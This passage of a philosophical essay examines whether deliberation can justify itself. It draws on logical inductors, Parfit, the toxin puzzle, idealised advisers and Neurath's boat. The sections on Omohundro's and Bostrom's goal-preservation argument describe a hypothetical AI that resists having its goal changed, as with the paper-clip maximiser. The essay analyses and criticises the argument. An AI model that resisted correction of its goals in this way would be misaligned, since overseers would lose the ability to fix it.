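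A simpler argument still produces a contradiction in both logics. The logician Richard Montague published a version of it in 1963. The argument uses the sentence N, "Ruth does not know N." If Ruth knew N, it would be true, since only truths are known, and then she would not know it. So she doesn't know N. That is N itself, so we have proved N. In Ahrenbach's logics, a person knows everything provable in the logic, so Ruth does know N, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't use positive introspection. To avoid the contradiction, we would have to restrict self-reference, which Ahrenbach doesn't want to do, or give up one of the principles his logics keep.

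Giving up positive introspection doesn't help Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's machine either. Step 4 holds for proofs in any ordinary theory of arithmetic, so a designer can't remove it while the machine still reasons in such a theory.

### A reasoner that trusts its later self

The machine's problem comes from requiring proof before every action. People trust their own reasoning without proving that it is sound. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner, called a *logical inductor*, that does something similar with probabilities. Every day it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, while a slower process gradually proves some of them. For example, if it has no quick way to work out a distant digit of pi, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

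Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor by treating a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 60% means a price of 60 cents. If the reasoner kept pricing some easily recognised kind of theorem at 60 cents, a trader could keep buying shares and collecting a dollar for each. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant's team proved that a computer program can meet this condition.

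They also proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own later probabilities. On average, it doesn't expect them to be higher or lower than its present ones, but that alone isn't trust. A reasoner might give a statement a probability of 50% today and expect that, if the statement is true, it will be certain tomorrow that the statement is false, and if the statement is false, it will be certain that it is true. The probability it expects to give tomorrow would still average 50%, even though it expects to be completely wrong.

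Under a better definition of self-trust, a reasoner that learns it will later give a statement a probability above *p* should give it a probability of at least about *p* now. For example, if you learned that you would be more than 80% sure of a theorem after another month's work, you should be at least about 80% sure of it now.

This definition is still slightly too strong. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a brain scanner who asks how likely you think it is that "you will give this claim a probability below 80% at ten o'clock tomorrow". If you learn that your probability will be above 80% then, the claim is false, so you should now give it a probability near zero. A logical inductor rightly fails the definition for the same reason.

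Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by making the information less exact. They replace the sharp line at 80% with a signal that strengthens gradually as the later probability rises through a narrow range there. Self-trust then holds, but only in the long run. The errors shrink towards zero, with no useful guarantee of how soon they become small. The known program is also extremely inefficient, and it forms beliefs without making decisions. The theorem shows that a reasoner can trust itself in this way without contradiction, but it doesn't provide a practical way to approve a successor.

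### Confidence without proof

A logical inductor also comes to trust the process that supplies its proofs. If the theory behind that process is consistent, the inductor becomes nearly certain that no contradiction will turn up within a million steps, or any other computable number of steps. It never becomes completely certain that none will *ever* turn up, because the theory can't prove this. Löb's theorem rules out a certain kind of proof, but a reasoner can still gain strong confidence from evidence.

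Mathematicians are in much the same position with ordinary arithmetic. They can't prove it consistent using only its own axioms, but they find the axioms obviously true, and nobody has found a contradiction in more than a century of use. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved it consistent using a principle from outside it. A sceptic can question that principle, but this is no special reason to doubt arithmetic, since even a proof from its own axioms would have persuaded only people who already trusted them.

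Ruth is even less constrained, because she doesn't reason from a fixed set of axioms. She can change her mind about what counts as a good reason, and she can learn how her past decisions turned out.

Engineers who build self-modifying programs also rely mostly on evidence. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues discuss coding agents, AI programs that write software and, in this case, edit their own code. Such systems usually keep the versions that score best on programming tests, on the assumption that these will also produce the best further versions. Wang and colleagues found that test scores and the capacity for further improvement don't match well, so a high score can be good evidence that a program writes good code without showing that it will produce a good successor.

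Those who want proof have a reasonable argument when a system will change itself many times. If each change has an independent 99.9% chance of being safe, a thousand changes have only about a 37% chance of all being safe. But this calculation assumes that nobody notices and reverses a bad change, and that every change puts the whole system at risk. A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about research on such systems, suggests keeping part of the learning process fixed while the rest becomes more capable. The reader still thinks the problem Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raised is important for an AI that rewrites itself completely. Designers would still have to decide whether to trust the fixed part, but they could study it for years before switching the system on.

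## Whether a decision procedure can settle its own goals

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's machine starts with a goal its designers chose and only has to work out which actions will achieve it. Ruth's list also started from goals, because she had to care about money, craft and her children before she could weigh anything. If a decision procedure could show that its own goals were right, it would have a good claim to final authority. One reason for doubt is that people who apply a procedure correctly sometimes conclude that they would do better to stop using it.

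### When a theory recommends its own replacement

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) studied such cases using the *self-interest theory*. According to this theory, each person's one supremely rational ultimate aim is that their own life go as well as possible for them, so it is irrational for anyone to do what they believe will be worse for them.

Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who wants above all to write the best books she can. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses and is depressed for a while. If she worked less, her books would be slightly worse and she would be happier. Kate is a hedonist about her interests, so she thinks she acts irrationally whenever she overworks.

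Kate could stop work at six o'clock, but she would do so reliably only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. By her own theory, it would be irrational for her to weaken the desire that makes her overwork. Parfit calls this *rational irrationality*. Kate can regret her exhaustion and still think she has the best set of desires available to her.

He makes the same point with a more extreme case, based on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on threats. A robber breaks into your house and orders you to open the safe, or he will shoot your children one by one. The police are fifteen minutes away. If you give him the gold, he may kill all of you so that nobody can identify his car. If you refuse, he may kill a child to show he is serious. You drink a drug that makes you very irrational for a short time, then reel about the room, telling him to kill your children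 because you love them. Threats can no longer get him anything, so his best option is to run away.

Taking the drug is rational, but what you do under its influence isn't. Parfit uses the case to argue against the principle that if it is rational to give yourself a disposition, and irrational to lose it, then acting on that disposition can't be irrational.

Kate can go on believing the self-interest theory while she overworks, but other people might have to give it up. Suppose your car breaks down in a desert at night, and you offer the only passing driver a large reward to take you home, payable when you arrive. You can't lie convincingly, and you never do what you believe will be worse for you. Paying once you are home would be worse for you, so you know that you wouldn't pay. The driver can tell, and he leaves you there. You would have been better off if you were someone who keeps promises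 even when keeping them is worse for you.

Perhaps you could become such a person only by believing that keeping a costly promise is rational, which the self-interest theory denies. The theory would then imply that you should stop believing the theory. You might need a hypnotist to change your belief, and the hypnotist would also have to make you forget the visit, since it is hard to keep a belief you know you acquired only because it was useful. If the same were true of everyone, the theory would be *self-effacing*, meaning that by its own standard nobody should believe it.

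### Whether a self-effacing theory can be true

Parfit argues that such a theory could still be true. He imagines that Satan knows which theory of rationality is best and arranges for belief in it to have bad effects by that theory's own standard. People would be better off believing something else, but Satan's interference wouldn't change which theory was best.

Even if the self-interest theory recommends replacing it with another belief, that recommendation doesn't support the new belief. If the theory is true, a belief that contradicts it is false, and if the theory is false, its recommendation is no reason to accept the belief. Parfit adds a story about two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can force the other to work for him. The victim makes himself ignore all threats and comes to believe that ignoring them is always rational. This should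 free him, because nobody gains by threatening him. But one day the bully forgets that the victim ignores threats and demands a coconut. The victim refuses, and the bully blows them both up. Parfit thinks it was rational for the victim to acquire his belief but irrational to refuse the coconut.

A critic can reply that people want a theory of rationality to help them decide, and a theory they have to abandon can't do that. Bernard Williams made a similar complaint about consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever makes the outcome best. He argued that if everyone had to stop believing it, it would no longer determine how anyone thinks. Parfit answers that it would still have had an effect, because following it would have led people to their new beliefs.

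Parfit recognises that this answer works only while the new beliefs keep producing good results. Suppose everyone used hypnosis to adopt a stricter morality because it led to better outcomes, and fifty years later some part of it made nuclear war more likely. Nobody would remember that people had adopted it for its results, so nobody would see the greater risk of war as a reason to revise it. Parfit suggests that a few people should continue to believe the original theory and keep evidence of what had happened, so that they could warn the rest.

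Parfit is right that a theory can be true without being usable, much as Arpaly's account of rationality can be correct without serving as an instruction manual. But the critic is right about guidance, because people who give up a theory completely can no longer tell by its standards whether the change has gone wrong, so they need somebody who still accepts it.

### The toxin puzzle

Parfit's traveller in the desert could solve his problem if he could decide now to pay later. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) reduces such a case to the intention alone. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a certain toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning and you can keep it whether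 or not you drink the toxin.

To put numbers on this, suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the illness.

| | You drink the toxin | You don't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to drink it at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You didn't intend to | −$10,000 | $0 |

By the afternoon the scan is over, and you are $10,000 better off if you don't drink, whether or not you have the million. You know this in advance, so at midnight you expect not to drink the toxin, which means you don't intend to drink it. You could try intending now and changing your mind later, but if that is your plan, you still don't intend to drink it.

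The contract rules out obvious tricks, such as hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink, agreeing to forfeit your fortune to a political party you hate if you don't, or paying a hypnotist to implant the intention. Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, so people can't simply command themselves to have them. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink, but you have no reason to drink. He compares intentions with beliefs, which people can't adopt simply because someone offers to pay them.

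Edward McClennen, who wrote a book on such problems in 1990, thought that a rational person could win the money. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will want later and adopts only plans she will then want to carry out. She foresees that she won't drink, so she can't form the intention and gets nothing. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan with the best overall result and follows it because she adopted it. She intends to drink, collects the million, drinks and is ill for a day. Counting the illness as a loss, she still ends up $990,000 ahead.

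Kavka mentions that promising yourself that you will drink might work if you were one of the "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises. On McClennen's view, these people are not irrational. The sophisticated chooser can reply that the larger payment doesn't show that drinking was rational, because the billionaire is paying people for a disposition to act badly, just as Schelling's robber in effect rewards people for going mad.

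David Gauthier also defended drinking the toxin, but he came to think that some plans are not worth keeping. He then held that it is rational to carry out a plan if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because without the plan you would have had nothing. Paying the driver in the desert also passes, since otherwise you would have spent the night there. Refusing the coconut fails, because the victim dies, and he would have been alive, though enslaved, if he had never become a threat-ignorer. This is a sensible answer about the coconut, but a bully who knew that his victim used Gauthier's test would know that threats still worked.

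Michael Bratman rejected both approaches. He thought people need fairly stable plans, because they have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. But he also asked whether someone would be glad, once the plan was over, that they had stuck to it. Suppose a pianist plans to have only one glass of wine before her performance, and at dinner she wants a second. If she drinks it, she will regret it by the end of the evening, so she should keep to her plan. Someone who drinks the toxin will look back on a day of pointless illness, since the money was already in the bank. On Bratman's account, a rational person would therefore not drink the toxin, and if she knows this about herself, she can't win the money.

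The disagreement is about what to compare drinking with. The sophisticated chooser looks only at what can still happen, Gauthier looks at what would have happened without the plan, and Bratman looks at how the choice will seem afterwards. Each chooses correctly by their own comparison, so we can't use the puzzle to tell which comparison is right, just as we couldn't use Ana's and Ben's forecasts to tell which of them to believe. Outside philosophy, Bratman's test is often the most useful. If Ruth had decided to stay at the water company for two more years, and one Sunday evening she wanted to resign, she could ask whether she would probably be glad in two years' time that she had stayed.

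### Why an agent might protect its goals

Kate would willingly change some of her desires if that made her happier, because happiness is her ultimate aim. It is harder to see what could lead someone to change an ultimate aim. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their *utility functions* (the rules they use to score possible outcomes) from modification. Nick Bostrom later made a similar argument about intelligent agents in general, which runs roughly as follows.

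1. A rational agent judges every action by how well it serves the agent's present final goal.
2. Changing that goal is itself an action.
3. An agent with a new goal would stop working for the old one.
4. The old goal would therefore probably go unachieved, or be achieved less fully.
5. So, judged by the present goal, the change is a bad one, and the agent will avoid it.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine whose only final goal is to make paper clips. As it becomes more intelligent, it gets better at making them, and it may eventually turn everything within reach into paper clips. It could understand that people find this horrifying, but it would still try to stop them from giving it a kinder goal, because that would lead to fewer paper clips.

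The reasoning has some appeal for people too. A grandmother would probably refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to her grandchildren and passionate about stamps, even if she were assured that she would enjoy the stamps more than she now enjoys the children. She would refuse because she wants the children to have someone who loves them. A smoker, by contrast, might gladly take a pill that removed his craving, since the craving isn't one of his final goals.

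Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might have reason to change its goal if others respond to what it wants. A paper-clip machine that expected blackmail could make itself hate giving in so much that nobody would bother to threaten it, as the victim on the island tried to do. But it would make this change because it expected the change to produce more paper clips, so it would still be acting on its old goal.

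Even if the argument works, it concerns only whether a goal will last. The paper-clip machine would approve of its goal for the same reason that a machine with any other goal, such as curing diseases, would approve of its own, so this approval is no evidence that the goal is worth having.

### Whether a better understanding could change a goal

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the "finality argument" and rejects it. He first considers the objection that people do change their ultimate goals, as when a political activist decides to devote her life to her family. Defenders reply that most people never had a single final goal, because evolution left them with a jumble of instincts and social influences, and different ones dominate at different times. Totschnig thinks this reply has some force but denies that it explains every case.

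His main objection is that an agent's goal isn't separate from its beliefs about the world, partly because those beliefs determine what it takes the goal to mean. He borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen. If a machine has used up all the paper, and everyone who might have used the clips, do the bent wires it is making still count as paper clips? A machine that decided they didn't would have a reason to stop long before that point. A technical definition wouldn't settle every such question, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. If someone in the eighteenth century had left us money to collect phlogiston, which chemists then thought burning things released, we would have to decide whether to give up or to work out what the donor would have wanted had he known about oxygen.

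Totschnig's example shows that an agent may do something its designers never expected while still pursuing what it calls the same goal. But the agent in the example has only interpreted its goal, and hasn't judged whether the goal is worth pursuing.

His second reason is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. In Totschnig's view, it would know that no one has reason to pursue a goal unless some value or principle supports it. If it found nothing to support making paper clips, it would drop that goal and adopt one that its values did support. He concludes that we needn't fear a machine that makes paper clips forever, but that we also can't hope to control a superhuman machine by choosing its goal.

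This argument moves too quickly from understanding to motivation. An atheist can learn canon law well enough to teach it without feeling bound by it. A machine might likewise understand what philosophers mean by a justified goal, agree that nothing justifies making paper clips, and still make them. Hume would have expected this, since he thought beliefs motivate only those who already care about something. If the machine did care about having justified goals, a defender of the finality argument could say this had been its real final goal all along. And if every goal needs support from a value, one can ask what supports the value. Totschnig's answer depends on where values come from, which he admits is an unsolved problem.

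A weakness of the finality argument is that it assumes an agent with one well-defined final goal. Nobody wrote such a goal into Ruth, or into recent AI language models, whose aims, if they have any, come from training. For agents like these, there is also the question of what their final goals are.

### Asking a better-informed self

Perhaps Ruth's goals are whatever a wiser version of her would choose. Peter Railton gave the best-known theory of this kind in 1986. He imagines a version of a person who has full and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Philosophers call this imagined person an *ideal adviser*. On Railton's account, what is good for a person is what their ideal adviser would want the *actual* person to want.

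Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. He has to consider what is good for the actual Lonnie because their situations differ. For example, the actual Lonnie might badly need a medical handbook that a fully informed Lonnie would have no use for.

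The theory works well for Lonnie because he already wants to feel better and is wrong only about how to do it. For choices between whole lives, David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that anyone could be informed enough to give the advice. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser would need to know what each is like for the person living it. But part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community may be not knowing what life outside offers. An adviser who remembers living outside can't have that experience, and one who forgets it can't compare the two lives. Even if she could live each life in turn, with her memory wiped in between, and then recover all the memories at once, it isn't clear why her judgement at that moment should be right, since she might have reacted differently if she had recovered them in another order.

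Rosati also questions the adviser's authority. Someone who had absorbed all those lives would have a different character, and Ruth could reasonably ask why that woman's wishes should decide what is good for her. Ruth would defer to a doctor about a rash because the doctor is more likely to be right. But on Railton's theory, the adviser's wishes determine what is good for Ruth, so there is no independent fact for the adviser to be right about. Sobel suggested that an adviser used to near-perfection might regard an ordinary life much as we regard life after a severe brain injury, and decide that her actual self would be better off dead.

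A defender can limit the adviser's knowledge to what bears on the choice. Ruth then needs only someone who has worked in both the office and the workshop, not someone who has lived every human life. This avoids much of the problem, but somebody has to decide which facts and experiences matter, and that decision already involves a view about what is good for her.

### Choosing among idealised selves

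In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) applies this problem to every way of improving a person's judgement. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealised version of them would value it. Different ways of idealising someone may produce different values, and he argues that no way of idealising has authority unless people choose to give it authority.

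Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its favourite world, which is full of tiny mirrored machines bouncing light around in complicated patterns. It can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or gone wrong, and on the view he is examining, there is no independent truth about value to check its judgement against.

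The problem also arises with less exotic changes. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad arguments, but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would make her one too. If her idealised self has read the book, she ought to value only herself, but if not, she ought to go on caring about others. Before reading it, she would call the change brainwashing, but afterwards she would say the book had opened her eyes. The order in which she reads books might also matter.

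Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the right idealisation. One is to find a procedure that is best whatever a person's attitudes are, such as giving them all the facts. But facts alone don't settle how much Ruth should care about craft compared with security. If we add that she should decide calmly, or with more empathy, we are already judging which states of mind to trust.

Another is to use the procedure that the person actually favours. But people are often as unsure about which procedure to use as about everything else, and they can be wrong. Someone might favour a procedure that would lock in all his present prejudices. It also isn't obvious why his opinions about procedures should overrule his other values. If careful reflection were leading Ruth to stop caring about her children, she might sensibly conclude that something was wrong with the reflection.

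The third way is to use the procedure that an idealised self would choose. But this is circular, because we need to know which idealised self to ask. If we require only that the person a procedure produces approve of it, far too many procedures will pass, just as Lewis's immodest methods easily passed their test. A man brainwashed into valuing only paper clips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing, since he would think it had shown him what matters.

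One reply is that different idealisations might agree. Carlsmith accepts this possibility and thinks partial agreement would also be useful. Probably none of his plausible idealised selves would want him to spend his life eating bricks, so he can conclude that doing so would be a mistake, even if they disagree about much else. Similarly, Ruth doesn't need a complete theory of her ideal self to know that she shouldn't take a job that would ruin her health and benefit no one.

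The altruist who reads the novel could lose something she cares about now if she bets that her idealised selves will agree. The bet may be safe for a person with no firm values, who would lose nothing if her idealised selves disagreed because no answer would be better than any other.

Carlsmith concludes that people can treat their imagined selves as advisers, and listen to some more than others, but can't leave the whole decision to them. Even a fully informed person couldn't decide what to do by asking what she would do if she were fully informed. At some point she simply has to choose, and Carlsmith thinks such choices partly create a person's values. He admits he hasn't worked out what makes these choices more than arbitrary.

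### Neurath's boat

An image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath suggests how goals could be more than arbitrary. Neurath compared people who want to improve their scientific knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Philosophers have since applied the image to values too.

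Ruth could rebuild her goals in this way. She might ask why security matters so much to her, and find that she mainly wants her children to be comfortable and to be free of worry herself. If a smaller salary would be enough for both, she has a reason to care less about the larger one. While she thinks about this, she takes her concern for her children for granted. Another time she might rely on her other values to ask whether her children still want her at home every evening. But she couldn't suspend all her goals at once and choose the best set, because she would have nothing left to choose by. The same is true of any procedure that compares options by how well they serve some goal.

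These revisions aren't arbitrary, because Ruth bases each one on what she learns and on other things she cares about. But goals can be consistent with each other and still be bad. A loyal member of a cruel sect might adjust each of his goals to fit the rest and become more consistently cruel. He is more likely to change his goals if he still has some kindness and something from outside stirs it, such as an argument with his sister or the sight of someone he has hurt.

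Small changes to a person's goals can also add up to very different goals. Suppose a young campaigner takes a job at a bank to pay for her campaigning. She comes to value her colleagues, then the bank's success, and after twenty years she thinks her old cause was childish. She approved of every step at the time. She sees the change as growing up, though her younger self would call it corruption, and no neutral set of goals can settle which of them is right. To guard against this, she can stop now and then to ask what her younger self would have said, and whether she has an answer that doesn't depend on her salary.

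The image also explains why the finality argument is most convincing for Bostrom's machine. An agent whose only final goal is to make paper clips has a boat with one plank, and nothing to stand on while replacing it. Someone with several final goals can use some of them to question another, though defenders of the argument treat this jumble of motives as a flaw in human design. Ruth can doubt how much security is worth because she also cares about her children, her craft and her Sunday evenings.

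## Deliberation as one authority among several

Ruth can use some of her goals to question others, and perhaps she can do the same with her guides. She might use her list and her unease to correct each other, and her sister's advice to correct both. On this view, deliberation has authority, so its verdict counts for more than a passing impulse. But emotion, custom and advice also have authority and may sometimes overrule deliberation, and deliberation may not always be what decides when they can.

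The last part is the most controversial. The social worker trusts a feeling over a child's file because her records show that such feelings are usually right. She could accept the first two parts and still treat deliberation as the final authority.

### Four ways to share authority

A person can weigh each guide by its track record. Someone buying a used car might consider both a mechanic's opinion and her own liking for the car, but give the mechanic's opinion more weight. This requires good records, which people rarely have. Ruth's lists were right in seven decisions out of ten, but tossing a coin for each decision would get at least seven right about one time in six.

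Another option is to divide decisions by subject. A couple might choose their mortgage with a spreadsheet and their daughter's name by how it sounds to them. They don't have to compare the guides every time, but some decisions belong to more than one subject. Ruth's decision is about both money and how she wants to spend her days.

People can also follow deliberation by default but treat another guide, such as a feeling, as a veto or as an alarm that prompts them to reconsider. Walkers might follow their planned route unless someone in the group feels unsafe. If the feeling is a veto, they turn back, and if it is only an alarm, they stop and check the map again. A guide can be useful in this role even if it is not good at choosing routes. But vetoes usually favour doing nothing, so a person who lets every fear block a change will change very little.

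When guides are ranked in a fixed order, people always follow one first and consult the others only on questions it leaves open. Plato put reason first, and a devout person might put scripture first. If deliberation always comes first, the thesis that it is only one authority among several is false. A fixed order is easy to follow, but it offers no protection when the first guide is wrong. How much protection people need from deliberation depends on how it goes wrong.

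### Reasoning in defence of a conclusion

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, argue that people evolved the ability to reason mainly to argue with each other. A speaker gives reasons to persuade people who won't simply take her word, and her listeners check those reasons to avoid being misled. If so, people should be good at finding support for their own side and faults in the other side's case, but less good at finding faults in their own.

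In experiments that Mercier and Sperber discuss, participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly tested for an unhealthy enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some of them that the test often gave false alarms. Those with a bad result cited this as a reason to doubt the test, while those with a good result gave it little weight.

People may also choose what they can justify over what they want. In another experiment, participants chose between a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach, worth two dollars, and a small heart-shaped one worth fifty cents. More than half thought they would enjoy the heart more, but 68% chose the cockroach. Mercier and Sperber suggest that size and price are easy to defend as reasons, whereas disgust seems irrational.

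Their best evidence comes from comparing people alone with people in groups. In a well-known puzzle, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on the back? The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the 4, which can't break it. About 10% of people solve the puzzle alone, but about 80% got it right in experiments where groups discussed it. Transcripts show that most members changed their minds only after someone convinced them, so they weren't just copying whoever seemed cleverest.

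*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people judge their own arguments too gently. In the first experiment, 237 participants solved five logic problems and explained their answers. They then saw answers and explanations that supposedly came from other participants. For one problem, the researchers secretly attributed a different answer to the participant and presented the participant's own explanation as someone else's. About half said afterwards that they had noticed. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument, and they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones (66% against 41%). Participants who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the switch, so the result mostly describes people who understood the problem less well.

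None of this shows that deliberation usually fails. Mercier and Sperber think reasoning usually leads to good decisions, because good decisions tend to be easier to justify, and point out that demonstrations of error are easier to publish than reports of success. Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, replies that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people came to use it for reflection and for decisions with serious consequences.

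Some apparent bias may also be sensible, since it is often reasonable to judge a new argument partly by what one already believes. *Reasoning about climate change* reports an experiment that varied how much people deliberated about arguments on the subject. Deliberating made their assessments fit their existing beliefs about the climate more closely, but it didn't make them rely more on their party loyalties. *Susceptibility to poor arguments* found that more reflective people were better at spotting fallacies, especially fallacies that supported their own views. It compared different people, though, so it doesn't show that thinking for longer makes any one person fairer.

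The evidence suggests that people have most reason to doubt their deliberation when it leads to a conclusion they already wanted to believe. If Ruth had hoped to leave and her list still favoured staying, she would have more reason to trust the result than if she had hoped to stay. She could also show the list to someone who thinks she should leave.

### What customs may know

Deliberation can also fail because nobody has the information it needs. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's best-known example is cassava, a starchy root. Some varieties contain enough cyanide to poison people. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid from the fibre and starch. They boil the liquid to make a drink and leave the rest for two days before baking it into bread.

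The early steps remove most of the cyanide and the bitterness, and anyone who skipped them would soon feel ill. Without the two-day wait, the bread would still contain enough cyanide to cause goitre or nerve damage over many years, and hardly anyone could trace those illnesses to it. Henrich concludes that the Tukanoans wait because they trust their custom, and that evolution favoured people with this kind of trust. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, reports his view that the culture is smarter than the people in it. Clarke and Heyes (2016), in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, sympathise with the general claim that humans can live in so many habitats because of what their cultures have accumulated, not because individuals are clever.

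Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, suspected a simpler explanation and asked Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide at each stage, whether the wait affected the taste. She answered that the mixture ferments, which gives the bread a sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people there prefer it. Waiting also takes no work. Mercier and Morin accept that the Tukanoans may like this taste only because they grew up with it, and suggest testing this by offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

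If the bread does taste better, the example is weak evidence that people copy customs blindly. The thesis about deliberation doesn't depend on blind copying. A cook in a hurry who didn't mind bland bread would find no reason to wait, however carefully she thought, and she would be wrong. In a comment on the post, a reader quotes the doctor Hans Rosling's account of an outbreak of paralysis in 1981. After a terrible harvest, farmers sold all their processed cassava at a high price, came home hungry and ate the roots straight from the fields. Everyone knew the roots needed three days of processing, but nobody had heard of a poisoning, because everyone had always processed them.

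A custom's survival shows only that people could live with it under the conditions they faced. It may have lasted because it benefited the powerful, as slavery did in Huck's town. If Ruth's relatives have always stayed with one employer for life, that may have made sense when employers offered secure jobs and generous pensions. She should ask whether employers still offer these before giving the custom much weight.

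### Following the best arguer

A person who accepts every argument she can't refute can be talked into false beliefs by people who argue better than she does. The blogger Scott Alexander describes this problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first published in 2013. When he was young, he read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and thought he was obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and thought they were obviously right, and then he thought the same of the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive but contradicted each other. Since they couldn't all be right, he concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology say.

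Alexander defends this on the grounds that a convincing argument is evidence only to the extent that true conclusions get convincing arguments more often than false ones do. Suppose you give a strange theory a 2% chance of being true. If skilled writers can make 90% of theories sound convincing, whether they are true or false, then hearing a convincing argument for it should leave your estimate at 2%. If they can do this for 90% of true theories but only 30% of false ones, the argument should raise your estimate to about 6%.

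In effect, he lets his sense that a conclusion is bizarre overrule his reasoning. A law student who commented on the essay offered a darker example. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, which learned people had supported with what seemed to be excellent arguments. The only judge who dissented gave no reasons. The student admits that the judge may just have been lucky.

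The veto preserves false beliefs as well as true ones. A man who grew up among astrologers will find it bizarre to hear that astrology doesn't work. Alexander therefore limits the veto to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He is also glad that some people never learn to ignore arguments, because they are the ones who can discover that everyone else is wrong about something basic.

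### Salamon's advice

In *Making your explicit reasoning trustworthy* (2010), Anna Salamon tries to make deliberation safer. She agrees that it often leads people astray. Some of her friends, for example, took literal honesty so seriously that they refused to click "I agree" on the user agreements for video games. But she compares explicit reasoning to a friend who is often wrong but doesn't have to be silenced if you know what he tends to be wrong about.

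Her main advice is to study track records. People who follow a custom may explain it badly and still get good results, so one should look at the results, without assuming that tradition is always better. She also recommends approaching an important question from several directions. If the answers differ, people are missing something and should look for it rather than just taking a vote.

Salamon warns people whose opinions swing with whatever they last read. If you can predict that a pile of books will convert you, she says, you should move towards their conclusion now. A reader objected that immersion in almost any doctrine, true or false, would change his views. He has a point, since books can be predictably persuasive without being good evidence, as Velikovsky's were.

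Salamon thinks a person should keep both guides in view, whichever one she acts on. For example, someone who believes in communism but has a sinking feeling on a tour of Stalin's Russia should work out what the feeling leads him to expect, and compare that with what his theory predicts. Ordinary wants can also keep theories in check, since a person who is hopelessly confused about the foundations of ethics will still want to pull a baby off a railway line.

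One commenter thought the harms Salamon cites, such as religious wars, came from putting ideals above self-interest and had little to do with reasoning. That may be true of the wars, but it doesn't fit another of her examples, a person who risks his life savings on a business because he feels 99% sure of it. A more serious problem is that people may be unable to discount a source properly even when they know it is unreliable. Salamon mentions studies suggesting this, but replies that keeping score should at least help.

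### Combining guides by their records

The advice to look for missing information is good when there is time. But suppose Omar has only until noon to choose between a flat by the station and a flat by the park. One would suit him better, and at the start he considers each equally likely to be that one. In the past, his deliberation has been right 75% of the time and his feelings 65%. Today his deliberation favours the station and his feelings favour the park.

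Suppose also that the guides are *independent*, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another any more or less likely. The conflict could have come about in two ways.

- The list is right and the feeling is wrong: 0.75 × 0.35 = 26.25% of all such choices.
- The list is wrong and the feeling is right: 0.25 × 0.65 = 16.25%.

The two guides therefore conflict in 42.5% of choices, and the list is right in about 62% of those (26.25 ÷ 42.5). Omar should still follow his list in those cases, but with less confidence than usual.

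Now his brother, who is also right 65% of the time, looks at both flats and prefers the park flat. The list is right and the other two guides are wrong in 0.75 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 9.2% of choices, and the reverse happens in 0.25 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 10.6%. The chance that the station flat is better falls to about 47%, so the two weaker guides together narrowly outweigh the stronger one.

This depends on the brother having made up his own mind. If he prefers the park only because Omar told him how it felt, his preference adds no evidence, and the figure goes back to 62%. He might also sometimes repeat Omar's feeling and sometimes judge independently.

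| Guides favouring the park, against Omar's list | Chance that the station flat is better |
|---|---|
| His feeling | 62% |
| His feeling and an independent brother | 47% |
| His feeling and a brother who repeats it half the time | 57% |
| His feeling and a brother who always repeats it | 62% |

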